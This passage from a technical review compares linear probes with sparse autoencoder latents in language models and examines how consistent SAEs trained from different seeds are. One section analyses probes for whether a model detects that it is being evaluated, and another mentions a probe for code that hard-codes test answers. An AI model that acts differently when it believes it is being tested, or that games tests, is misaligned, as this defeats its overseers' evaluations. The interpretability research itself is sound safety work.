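Any activation is approximately the overall mean plus three vectors, one for each attribute. To change the answer from Mary to John, the edit subtracts the vector for Mary, u(Mary), and adds the vector for John, u(John). The edit counted as accurate if the model then predicted the same token as it did with an activation from a real sentence about John. An SAE can attempt the same edit by swapping one latent for another. Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, even when trained on the task's own sentences, but two newer designs were competitive with it.

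Makelov and colleagues argued against scoring an SAE by matching its latents to the supervised vectors one by one. Several latents might represent "the answer is Mary", each in different contexts, and still allow good control. In their most extreme example, an SAE with about 100,000 latents has one for every combination of the two names and their order. Each decoder direction is then the sum of three supervised vectors. If those vectors are perpendicular and equally long, a decoder direction that includes u(Mary) has a cosine of only 1/√3, or 0.58, with it, even though the SAE describes every sentence perfectly.

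### Why an accurate probe can point elsewhere

A linear probe predicts its label from a score w · a + c. The weights w are trained to make that prediction accurate, and the most accurate weights may point in a different direction from the one in which the model stores the property.

Suppose a model stores a property with value z = 1 or −1 along a direction g, while something unrelated varies strongly along a direction f, both of length 1:

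a = zg + sf,

where s is large and independent of z. An accurate probe has to ignore s, so its weights must be perpendicular to f:

w = g − (g · f)f.

The score w · a is then z(1 − (g · f)²), so the probe recovers the property without error. But the cosine between w and g is only √(1 − (g · f)²). If g and f have a cosine of 0.8, this perfect probe has a cosine of 0.6 with g, the direction that stores the property. If g and f have a cosine of 0.98, the probe's cosine with g is 0.2, and an SAE latent that lies exactly along g would look like a poor match for the probe.

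A difference of means has the opposite weakness. In this example it equals 2g, which is the right direction because s averages out, but it classifies badly because s still affects its score. It points in the wrong direction when s and z are related. For example, if s is higher by m on average when z = 1, the difference of means is 2g + mf, which mostly represents s when m is large. Trained classifiers can have this problem too. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), a study of automated speaking tests, warns that a classifier's direction may mix the intended concept with correlated factors.

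High accuracy also does not determine a probe's weights. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trained logistic regression probes on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model, and varied only the penalty on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, but the most important latents changed. Of the 30 latents that mattered most to the unpenalised probe, 23 stayed in the top 30 under a mild penalty, 18 under a stronger one, and only 4 under the strongest. The latents reported as nearest to such a probe therefore depend partly on the choice of penalty.

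### Evaluation or deployment?

If models behave differently when they detect a test, safety benchmarks give little evidence of how they behave in use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such detection in 37 open models. In what they call an exploratory analysis, they also compared a probe with SAE latents in Google's Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, one of the smallest of these models.

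The probe at each layer is the difference between the mean activations on prompts from evaluation and deployment contexts, scaled to length 1. A prompt's score is the average projection of its tokens' activations onto that direction. AUROC is the probability that a random evaluation prompt scores higher than a random deployment prompt, which is 0.5 by chance. In Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.68 on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset and 0.745 on a set of prompts that varies format and context separately. The average over layers was below 0.5 on both sets. The probe is therefore a moderate detector at its best layer, and picking the best of 25 layers probably overstates its accuracy.

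No latent had an absolute cosine above 0.20 with the probe. The three nearest latents on the evaluation side had absolute cosines of 0.198, 0.196 and 0.184, and the three nearest on the deployment side had 0.179, 0.174 and 0.164.

Whether 0.198 exceeds chance depends on the dimension and the size of the dictionary. The model's activations have 1,152 entries. Nayan and colleagues do not state the SAE's width, but *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists the SAEs that Google released for Gemma 3, with widths from about 16,000 to about a million latents. The highest latent number in the evaluation study is 15,800, which fits the smallest width, 16,384. At that width, the calculation used for the LoRA adapters gives a median of 0.12 for the largest value expected by chance, counting both ends of the probe direction. If directions were isotropic, the probability of any latent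 reaching 0.198 would be below one in a million.

An error in the autoencoder's assumed width would hardly affect this comparison. Even with a million latents, the largest cosine expected by chance is 0.15, which is below all six reported cosines. The agreement is therefore highly significant relative to isotropic chance, but it is small. A cosine of 0.198 means that the nearest latent accounts for 3.9% of the probe direction's squared length.

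### Agreement about formatting

Nayan and colleagues interpreted some of the latents using their associated tokens. Latent 1009, the third nearest on the evaluation side, decodes to digits and capital letters. Latents 12439 and 14348, on the deployment side, decode to multilingual and Unicode fragments. Nayan and colleagues report no interpretation for the two nearest latents overall, 1841 and 6076, so the case for formatting is based on three of the six latents.

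Digits and capital letters would make sense as top tokens for a latent that detects benchmark format. The answer to a multiple-choice question is often "B" or "3", so a latent active just before the answer could promote those tokens. The top tokens alone cannot confirm this explanation.

More direct evidence comes from a second list, which ranks latents by how much their mean activation differs between evaluation and deployment prompts. The prompts come from a dataset by Viliana Devbunova that combines benchmark and casual formats with evaluation and deployment contexts. It allows something close to the two-sided test for words and meanings: keep the format and change the context, then keep the context and change the format. The mean activations of the three latents that most favour evaluation are:

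| Format | Context | Latent 134 | Latent 547 | Latent 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Deployment, formal | 27.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Benchmark | Deployment, rewritten | 33.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Benchmark | Evaluation | 34.9 | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Casual | Deployment, formal | 37.1 | 46.6 | 1.1 |
| Casual | Deployment, matched | 44.1 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| Casual | Evaluation | 49.3 | 44.6 | 0.04 |

Latent 547 tracks format. Its mean activation is at most 2.7 on benchmark prompts and at least 13.8 on casual ones. It appears to activate more on evaluation prompts only because one group, the matched casual deployment prompts, has a low mean that pulls down the deployment average. Nayan and colleagues describe it as a latent for question-and-answer scaffolding, which is hard to reconcile with how weakly it activates on benchmark prompts.

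They consider latent 15800 the one interpretable exception because its top tokens are "Statements" and words for "assertion" and "statement" in Hindi and Spanish. But a latent for evaluation should also be active on casual evaluation prompts, where its mean activation is 0.04, the lowest of all. Latent 15800 responds to the combination of benchmark format and evaluation, perhaps because those prompts share particular wording.

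Only latent 134 is higher for evaluation than for deployment in both formats. Its margin over the closer deployment group is 1.6 in benchmark format and 5.2 in casual format, but it is strongly active everywhere. Without knowing its top tokens or the spread of its activations, we can only treat it as a candidate for further tests.

The two lists of six share no latents, which is odd for a difference-of-means probe. On the prompts that define the probe, the difference in a latent's mean activation is also its weight in the SAE's reconstruction of the probe direction, so latents with large differences should tend to lie close to that direction. Overlapping decoder directions can weaken this relation, but a likelier reason for the mismatch is that the probe came from other prompts. In that case, the latents that separate evaluation from deployment depend on the dataset.

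The models' answers also appear to depend on formatting. When Nayan and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct directly whether a prompt was an evaluation, its AUROC was 0.676 on chat transcripts but 0.508 on Devbunova's prompts. Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each correctly classified over 90% of evaluation prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the deployment prompts in that format.

One could test the formatting explanation by repeating the comparison with a different probe, the difference between mean activations on benchmark and casual prompts. If the same latents were nearest to this probe, the original match would reflect format. The test would need the cosine values as well as the list of nearest latents, because decoder cosine is a loose guide to shared meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports a rank correlation of only 0.42 between the decoder cosine of two latents and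 the similarity of their written explanations.

### Other explanations for a low cosine

The probe might represent a real concept that the SAE spreads over many latents. An equally weighted sum of k perpendicular decoder directions has a cosine of 1/√k with each, so 25 latents would give cosines of 0.2. The six nearest latents in the evaluation study point towards different ends of the probe. If they are perpendicular to one another, they jointly account for about 20% of the probe's squared length.

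A single concept can be spread across several SAE latents. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) ranked SAE latents for Gemma-2-2B by how differently they respond to positive and negative texts. Cosine similarity with a sentiment probe fell quickly with rank, but several low-ranked latents were still close to the probe. Liu and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar latents. Adding neighbouring latents to the vectors that steer the model's sentiment raised their success rate by 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points, a small gain.

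This explanation is too easy to adopt after the fact. A dictionary of 16,384 directions almost certainly spans all 1,152 dimensions, so some weighted sum of latents reproduces any probe, including a meaningless one. Evidence that the concept is spread across latents would have to show that reconstructing the probe takes far fewer latents than reconstructing a random direction, and that those latents respond to evaluation in both formats.

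Alternatively, the SAE might have no latent for evaluation. Probes often succeed where no single latent does. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe that could combine all 256 dimensions predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUROC of 0.925, but no individual latent passed validation for that task. This could mean either that the SAE lacks a latent for the concept or that the concept is spread over many latents.

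The SAE also affects which concepts get a latent. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares SAEs for Qwen3-8B that reconstruct activations about equally well but compute latent activations differently. On eight classification datasets, the best single latent averaged 0.667 accuracy in the standard SAE and about 0.81 in two SAEs whose encoders use cosines instead of inner products. A concept can therefore seem absent with one SAE and present with another. Width may matter too. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with 262,000 latents for analysing directions found by supervised methods, although it adds that smaller ones may be useful. Repeating the comparison at that width would be an easy check.

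The significance could also be an artifact of the isotropic baseline. The formula for effective dimension gives a chance maximum of 0.198 when the directions fill about 430 dimensions instead of 1,152. Reblitz-Richardson measured effective dimensions far below 430 in other models, so the match could be ordinary for directions from the same activations. Only measuring the effective dimension in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct could settle this.

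For a difference of means, a permutation test gives a suitable baseline. Each shuffle of the evaluation and deployment labels produces a new difference of means, and its maximum cosine with the dictionary features reflects the uneven spread of the activations. Shuffling labels only among prompts of the same format also controls for formatting. If evaluation prompts are more often in benchmark format, every shuffled version keeps that imbalance, so a real probe that still scores higher must do so for another reason.

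The choice of probe may matter more than any of this. On rewritten questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a logistic regression probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct still had an AUROC of at least 0.98, while a difference-of-means probe was near chance. If Gemma-3-1B-Instruct is similar, Nayan and colleagues compared the SAE with the weaker kind of probe, and their result is weak evidence about the direction a trained classifier would find.

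### The part of a probe that the SAE leaves out

An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the remainder a − â is its reconstruction error. A probe that reads the original activation also reads this remainder. Its score, leaving aside the constant c, divides exactly into

w · a = w · b + h₁(w · d₁) + … + hₘ(w · dₘ) + w · (a − â).

The cosine between the probe and a latent reflects only the factor w · dᵢ. It doesn't include how active the latent is or the last term.

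Ignoring activity can have a large effect. Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using an SAE with 16,384 latents. They selected 16 latents by the size of w · dᵢ alone, and another 16 with a method that also used activations. The two sets shared only three latents. Removing the first set changed the probe's score by 16%, compared with 40% for the second.

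The last term, the SAE's reconstruction error, was the largest in a second, smaller test. This test used a published probe for Qwen3-8B that separates correct code from code that hard-codes the answers to the visible tests. The probe's margin, a measure of how clearly it separates the two, was 3.84 on the original activations. The SAE's reconstruction accounted for 1.00 of this (26%), and the error for 2.84 (74%).

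Tiwari and colleagues then removed the contributions of the latents best aligned with the probe from both the SAE's reconstruction and the original activation. This flipped about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the original activation. The results were similar when they took the latents' activations into account in choosing which ones to remove. Removing the top 50 flipped 32.7% of predictions on the reconstruction and 2.1% on the original activation.

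The gap arises because, even if an ablation removes the entire 1.00 that the reconstruction supplies, an average margin of 2.84 remains in the error, enough to leave most predictions unchanged. The selected latents explain the probe's predictions on reconstructed activations, but not the probe as its developers published it, which reads the original activations. Tiwari and colleagues therefore hold that one must check that the reconstruction preserves the probe's signal before interpreting latents as parts of a probe, and that this case fails the check.

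Good overall reconstruction does not guarantee this. Training minimises the total squared error, so if a property contributes 1% of an activation's squared length, an SAE can omit it and add only that 1% to the error, even if the property determines the label perfectly. In the experiment with true and false statements, the reconstructions had an average cosine of 0.89 with the original activations. A reconstruction with that cosine misses a perpendicular component 46% as long as the activation, which is large enough to contain a direction that a probe could use.

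Makelov and colleagues ran a related check, replacing an activation with its overall mean plus the SAE's error, E[a] + (a − â), which removes what the SAE captured and keeps what it missed. If GPT-2 small still favours the right name, the error contains information that the task needs. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences did well on this test, but SAEs trained on general web text did not. Gemma Scope 2's SAEs were trained on general text, with further training on chats for the instruction-tuned models, so they could also miss a specialised distinction such as evaluation versus deployment.

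For the evaluation-awareness probe, the check would require two more AUROC measurements, one on the reconstructed activations and one on the reconstruction errors. If the probe could separate the prompts using the errors but not the reconstructions, the part of its direction that overlaps with the nearest latents, at cosines of up to 0.198, would contribute nothing to detecting evaluations. Searching for better interpretations of those latents would then be pointless.

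## Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds

A probe and an SAE use different methods, so a weak match between them may reflect the methods rather than the model. Comparing two SAEs removes that difference, because they can share the language model, the training text and every setting except the random seed, a number that fixes their starting weights. In most experiments, the two dictionaries still differ substantially. If SAEs simply recovered the features that a model contains, the dictionaries would hold the same directions in a different order.

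### Pairing the latents

Since the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, a comparison must first pair them. Suppose that SAE A and SAE B have three latents each, with these decoder cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

When each latent in A is matched to its nearest neighbour in B, A1 and A2 both match B1, and A3 matches B3. All three cosine similarities exceed 0.7 and their mean is 0.82, even though B1 is matched twice and B2 has no match.

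One-to-one matching uses every latent exactly once, so there are six possible matchings here. If A1 is paired with B1, the best total is 0.80 + 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.80. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.55 + 0.75 + 0.90 = 2.20, the highest total of the six. The mean is 0.73, and only two pairs exceed 0.7. Two large dictionaries have too many possible matchings for any computer to list, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the dictionary size.

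Each method can mislead. Nearest-neighbour matching hides the fact that nothing in A corresponds closely to B2. One-to-one matching makes A1 look unmatched, even though B contains a direction whose cosine similarity with A1 is 0.80. The choice has mattered little for large dictionaries, where Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matched latents with both methods.

Measured agreement between seeds can depend heavily on the choice of similarity measure. Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 latents on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. Only 1% of latents had a neighbour in another seed's SAE with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For co-activation similarity, the share was 29% on stories about families and 31% on stories about animals.

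### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

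The matched cosines formed two peaks, one of close pairs and one of poor pairs, so the exact threshold matters less than it would for a single broad distribution. Chance matches between isotropic random directions cannot explain the upper peak, because with 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions, the calculation used for the LoRA adapters gives a median maximum cosine of about 0.15.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more active latents per token, and it rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs that penalise total activation than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number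 k of latents active. This may partly explain why earlier studies of smaller, penalised SAEs on GPT-2 reported over 90% overlap between seeds.

Latents that appeared with only one seed were often interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then scored how well the explanation distinguished 100 passages that activated the latent from 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72. Latents shared by more seeds tended to score higher, but many seed-specific ones also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865, although its cosine similarity with its matched partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A latent with a good explanation may therefore not appear in a second training run.

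Comparing seeds is informative only if the starting weights differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same seed, which may inflate matches between its layers. Brzozowski and Chung make a similar criticism of archetypal SAEs, which were designed to improve stability. They attribute the reported stability to the runs' shared starting point.

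### Consistency as a target

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat agreement between runs as an essential criterion for judging SAEs. If each run produces a different dictionary, findings about individual latents are hard to replicate, and researchers have to interpret the latents again for every new SAE. Methods that use a latent to steer a model or remove information also depend on the latent being more than an artifact of one run.

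Their measure, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, is the average absolute cosine after the best one-to-one matching:

consistency = (1/m) · max Σ |dᵢ · d′ₚ₍ᵢ₎|,

where m is the number of latents, p(i) is the partner of latent i, and the maximum is over all pairings. For the three-by-three example it is 0.73. Song and colleagues report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations and conclude that good design and training can make SAEs consistent.

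The mean cosine can be 0.80 even when many latents have no close counterpart. For example, if two thirds of the latents matched exactly and the rest had cosines of 0.4, the mean would be 0.80. This result therefore does not directly contradict the 42% and 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, which come from other SAEs and a stricter definition.

The theoretical case for consistency concerns when a sparse sum is unique. Take a dictionary that contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. With two active latents, the activation (2, 1) has at least two exact reconstructions:

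(2, 1) = 2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1)

(2, 1) = 1 · (1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2.

The spark condition excludes such cases. It holds if two different sets of latent activations, each with at most k nonzero entries, never produce the same reconstruction. Under a theorem that Song and colleagues adapt, two dictionaries that satisfy this condition and exactly reconstruct sufficiently varied data are identical apart from the order and scale of their directions.

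"Sufficiently varied" is a demanding requirement. The theorem guarantees uniqueness for a suitable set of k · C(m, k)² examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. With 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, the number of examples has more than 360 digits. Fewer may be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Real SAEs also never reconstruct their inputs exactly.

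Song and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. The average cosine similarity between learned and true features was 0.97 for the TopK SAE and 0.63 for the standard one. Agreement between seeds tracked agreement with the true features during training, so in this setting the first was a good proxy for the second.

### No unique decomposition, or a larger pool of features

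Instability has two competing explanations. One is that the activations have no unique decomposition, so each SAE divides them up differently. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) stresses that many large dictionaries can give the same reconstruction, and that even noiseless data determine the true dictionary only under strong assumptions. The other explanation is that the model has more real features than one dictionary can hold, so each SAE captures a sample of them. Interpretable latents that appear with only one seed fit the second explanation well, but they could also come from an arbitrary division of the data that happens to be easy to describe.

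Training many SAEs helps to separate these accounts. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were near that average. Many recurred in almost every SAE, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

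This rules out the simplest version of the pool, in which each SAE draws its latents evenly from a larger set, because every latent would then reappear at about the same rate. The pool could still be uneven, with common features that every SAE learns and many rare ones that few learn. Consistent with this, the unstable latents were rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones.

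A latent can also fail to reappear because the second SAE covers the same space with different directions. For example, one SAE might have four perpendicular decoder directions, and another might have the same four rotated so that each new direction has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every old one. No pair reaches a cosine of 0.7, yet both sets span the same four-dimensional space.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this when they trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents only from their decoder directions. It worked almost as well on an SAE from a different seed as on the SAE it was trained on, which would be impossible if unstable latents pointed in random directions. The directions that best summarised one SAE's unstable latents also summarised those of other SAEs well. But the region they share is large. Measured by effective rank, the unstable latents fill 59 to 65% of GPT-2's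 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain, on average, 59% of a direction's squared length, so general overlap between such subspaces is weak evidence.

Both explanations can be true at once. Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic model whose true features lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. A latent's failure to replicate therefore shows only that training did not single out real features, which the activations may still contain.

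Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, initialized new SAEs with the most frequently recurring (stable) directions, and trained them briefly. These SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones, whereas SAEs built from the least frequent directions did much worse. But the training made some stable directions less likely to recur in other SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable directions can be useful for reconstruction and are not just noise.

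### Can better training remove the instability?

If a unique decomposition exists, a better training method should find it more reliably. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE identifiable if independent runs, given unlimited data, produce nearly the same dictionary and latent activations, apart from order and sign. They prove that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the latent activations, because for some dictionaries any accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. For example, two SAEs could use the same three directions and still write the activation (2, 1) above as different sums.

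Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE, one after another. They allowed latents to have negative activations, added a penalty that pushes directions that are active together to be closer to perpendicular, and replaced the encoder with one that refines its output in five steps. They tested each version on synthetic data with 4,096 known directions and on Pythia-160M, using 4,096 latents. The table gives the average cosine between matched latents from two seeds, and the overlap of their active latents (the number active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either).

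| SAE | Cosine, synthetic | Overlap, synthetic | Cosine, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also with the penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also with the five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Two dictionaries with a consistency score of 0.8 may still represent the same token quite differently. In the ordinary TopK result for Pythia, each SAE has 40 active latents per token, and an overlap of 0.40 means that only about 23 of them correspond.

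On the synthetic data, which have a true sparse decomposition, the full method finds almost the same decomposition every time. On Pythia, the same method gives the lowest reconstruction error and the least stable latents of the four. Nelson and colleagues attribute the gap to difficulties in optimisation. We would also expect this gap if Pythia's activations had no unique sparse decomposition, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

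Other results show that at least part of the instability comes from training choices. Brzozowski and Chung's aligned training fixes the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at 1. On Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents, this made dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training and improved reconstruction. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied the amount of training data and the number of active latents. With 64 or 128 active latents, stability rose along an S-shaped curve during training, but with 256 it stayed near zero. Six statistics from a single SAE predicted, with an AUROC of 0.869, which of its latents were stable, so researchers can often identify latents that are likely to be unstable without training a second SAE.

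The share of latents that two seeds have in common thus depends partly on the training method, so it can't be used to estimate how much of a model's activity has a unique description.

### Letting one latent correspond to several

When feature splitting divides one latent into several, one-to-one matching can pair it with only one of the parts. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which moves quantities from one set of places to another with the least total work.

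The quantity here is a latent's energy, its average squared activation, divided by the total over its dictionary:

weight of latent j = E[hⱼ²] / Σ E[hᵢ²].

A transport plan specifies how much of each latent's energy goes to each latent of the other SAE. It must use up all the energy on one side and fill all the places on the other. Each unit of energy moved between two latents adds 2 × (1 − co-activation similarity) to the plan's total, an amount from 0 to 2. The discrepancy between the dictionaries is the smallest total among all such plans.

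For example, suppose that latent A1 of one SAE is split into B1 and B2 in the other, while A2 and B3 are identical. A1, B1 and B2 have one decoder direction, and A2 and B3 have another. The energy column gives sums of squares, since dividing every entry by 5 would not change the plan:

| Latent | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 30 |
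| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| B1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 25 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |

Both dictionaries have a total energy of 55. A1, B1 and B2 have the same activations as the three latents compared earlier, so the co-activation similarity of A1 is again 0.41 with B1 and 0.91 with B2. The costs per unit are 1.18 and 0.17. Moving energy from A2 to B3 costs nothing, and every other route costs 2. The cheapest plan sends 5 units from A1 to B1, 25 from A1 to B2, and 25 from A2 to B3. One sixth of A1 therefore corresponds to B1 and five sixths to B2. The discrepancy is

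(5 × 1.18 + 25 × 0.17 + 25 × 0) / 55 = 0.19.

A one-to-one matching would pair A1 with B2 and leave B1 without a partner, so B1 would look like a new feature in the second SAE. The transport plan shows that B1 is part of A1. The discrepancy is still above zero because the two SAEs divide the activity differently, even though their reconstructions are identical.

In a full dictionary, all latents share the same energy, so the fractions may not measure splitting as neatly. Suvorikova and colleagues also add a term that favours spreading energy over several partners, which makes the plan unique and easier to analyse. At the stronger of their two main settings for TinyStories-1M, the discrepancy on animal stories is about 0.38 between an SAE and itself, instead of zero, and 0.97 to 1.06 between SAEs from different seeds. They therefore used a weaker setting to study individual latents.

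At that setting, they examined two latents from different seeds whose top tokens included "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, 98.75% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this accounted for only 54.76% of the second. The second latent also corresponds to activity elsewhere in the first SAE. Classifying the two latents only as matching or not matching would hide this asymmetry.

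### Why the bootstrap resamples documents

The discrepancy depends on the sample of texts. A bootstrap estimates this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new sample of the same size from the existing one, with replacement, and recalculating the discrepancy. Suvorikova and colleagues draw whole documents and recompute the energies, costs and plans each time, using the same documents for every pair of SAEs.

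Their theory assumes that documents are independent. This assumption would be far less plausible for tokens, because a language model's activation at each token depends on the tokens before it. A story of 128 tokens therefore does not contribute 128 independent observations. The resemblance between neighbouring tokens also distorts permutation tests.

Correlation between tokens of the same document can make a confidence interval much too narrow. The animal sample has 768 documents of 128 tokens each, or 98,304 tokens. If a quantity had a correlation of 0.1 between tokens of the same document, the variance of its average would be 1 + 127 × 0.1 = 13.7 times as large as for independent tokens. A bootstrap over tokens treats them as independent, so its intervals would be about 3.7 times too narrow. The value 0.1 is only an illustration, but it shows that even weak correlation within documents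 can produce spurious significance.

Resampling documents cannot reveal kinds of documents that the sample lacks. In a synthetic test by Suvorikova and colleagues, each document had a 0.5% chance of being of a rare but influential type. Of 200 samples of 64 documents, 145 contained no document of this type, and every set of intervals computed from those 145 was wrong. Coverage was 27.5% instead of the intended 95%, but rose to 93.5% with samples of 4,096 documents. In a test without such rare documents, coverage was between 94.5% and 95.5%. Missing rare documents is a concern for latents active in only a few texts.

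The document bootstrap also treats the trained SAEs as fixed, so it leaves out variation between seeds. In the TinyStories-1M comparison between family and animal stories, variation between five seeds gave a standard error of 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 from sampling documents. The higher discrepancy on family stories remained significant when Suvorikova and colleagues used 20 seeds and included both sources of variation.

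The result from five SAEs on one small model did not generalise to three larger models (TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M). With ten seeds and 3,072 latents, the confidence intervals for the difference between the topics included zero in all three.

In every SAE examined, the latents with the most energy accounted for a smaller share of the discrepancy than of the energy. In the three larger models, the group with about half the energy contributed 16 to 29% of the discrepancy, and the group with the last 10% of the energy contributed 28 to 40%. In GPT-2, the high-energy group had only 6 to 11 latents. Across the larger models, latents in this group were active in most documents, often on punctuation and function words such as "the". A good energy-weighted score may therefore come largely from agreement about common tokens.

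### Stable but wrong

Checking whether stable latents match true features requires data whose features are known. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) generated vectors from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with 36 features active at a time. They trained two SAEs with 512 latents each, and compared every latent with its counterpart in the other SAE and with the nearest true feature. The two similarities correlated at 0.625. Latents that were more similar across the two SAEs tended to be closer to a true feature, but similarity between SAEs accounted for only 39% of the variance in similarity to the true features.

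One cluster of latents did not follow the trend because its latents were very similar across the SAEs but unlike any true feature. The cluster contained about 5 or about 15 latents per SAE, depending on the starting weights, and they were active much less often than others. Marks and colleagues could avoid the cluster by restarting training whenever too many latents were inactive early on. This raised the correlation only to 0.668, so most of the scatter had other causes.

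A check on activity would help catch latents like those in the cluster, but it would not catch errors that lower the training loss. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" and "lion" by perpendicular directions, both with strength 1 whenever the word "lion" appears. An SAE with a latent for each has a total activation of 2 on that word. If it turns off the "starts with L" latent and uses a single latent for the sum, the reconstruction is the same but the total activation is only √2, or about 1.41. If the training loss penalises total activation, merging the two directions into one latent therefore lowers the loss. Researchers call this absorption, because the specific latent absorbs the general one.

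SAEs trained from different seeds share the same training objective, so two of them may both learn a "starts with L" latent that does not activate on "lion". They would then agree perfectly on a mistaken version of the feature. Better optimisation would make such an error more consistent across seeds.

### What a new seed leaves unchanged

A new seed changes an SAE's starting weights but not the training text, so the same words appear together equally often in every run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the training activations.

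Suppose that "mortgage" appears in every training passage about home loans and nowhere else, and that at each "mortgage" token the model adds a direction w for the word and a perpendicular direction s for the subject. The SAE only ever receives the sum w + s. A single latent in the direction (w + s)/√2 reconstructs this sum exactly, whereas separate latents for the word and the subject would both have to be active. If SAEs trained from two seeds both learn this latent, they agree perfectly, as the two "bank" latents did earlier, but the latent's cosine with both w and s is 0.71.

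Adding seeds does not help, since even 96 SAEs would all be trained on the same pairing of word and subject. Training the second SAE on other text would help only if that text sometimes had one without the other, such as passages about home loans that don't use the word. In real text, a word and a subject rarely coincide so completely, but a strong association could have a similar effect on every seed.

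A latent's stability is partly related to the kind of feature it represents. In the GPT-2 experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the explanations for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. GPT-5 predicted whether a latent was stable from its explanation alone with an accuracy of 0.88. Unstable latents therefore tend to concern smaller surface details, such as word fragments and punctuation.

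Yet a latent for a phrase may be just as lexical as one for a fragment, and the stable group also included latents for single words. Paulo and Belrose give two examples of shared latents, a pair with a cosine of 0.75 that responds to percent signs and a pair with a cosine of 0.97 that responds to adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "frequently". The second pair might represent the idea of frequency or just a list of adverbs, and both SAEs could have learned either from the same text.

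## Matched features tested by intervention

Latents that match across two SAEs trained from different seeds may match only in direction. To test whether they also affect the model's output in the same way, researchers can remove each latent's contribution (ablation) and compare how the output changes.

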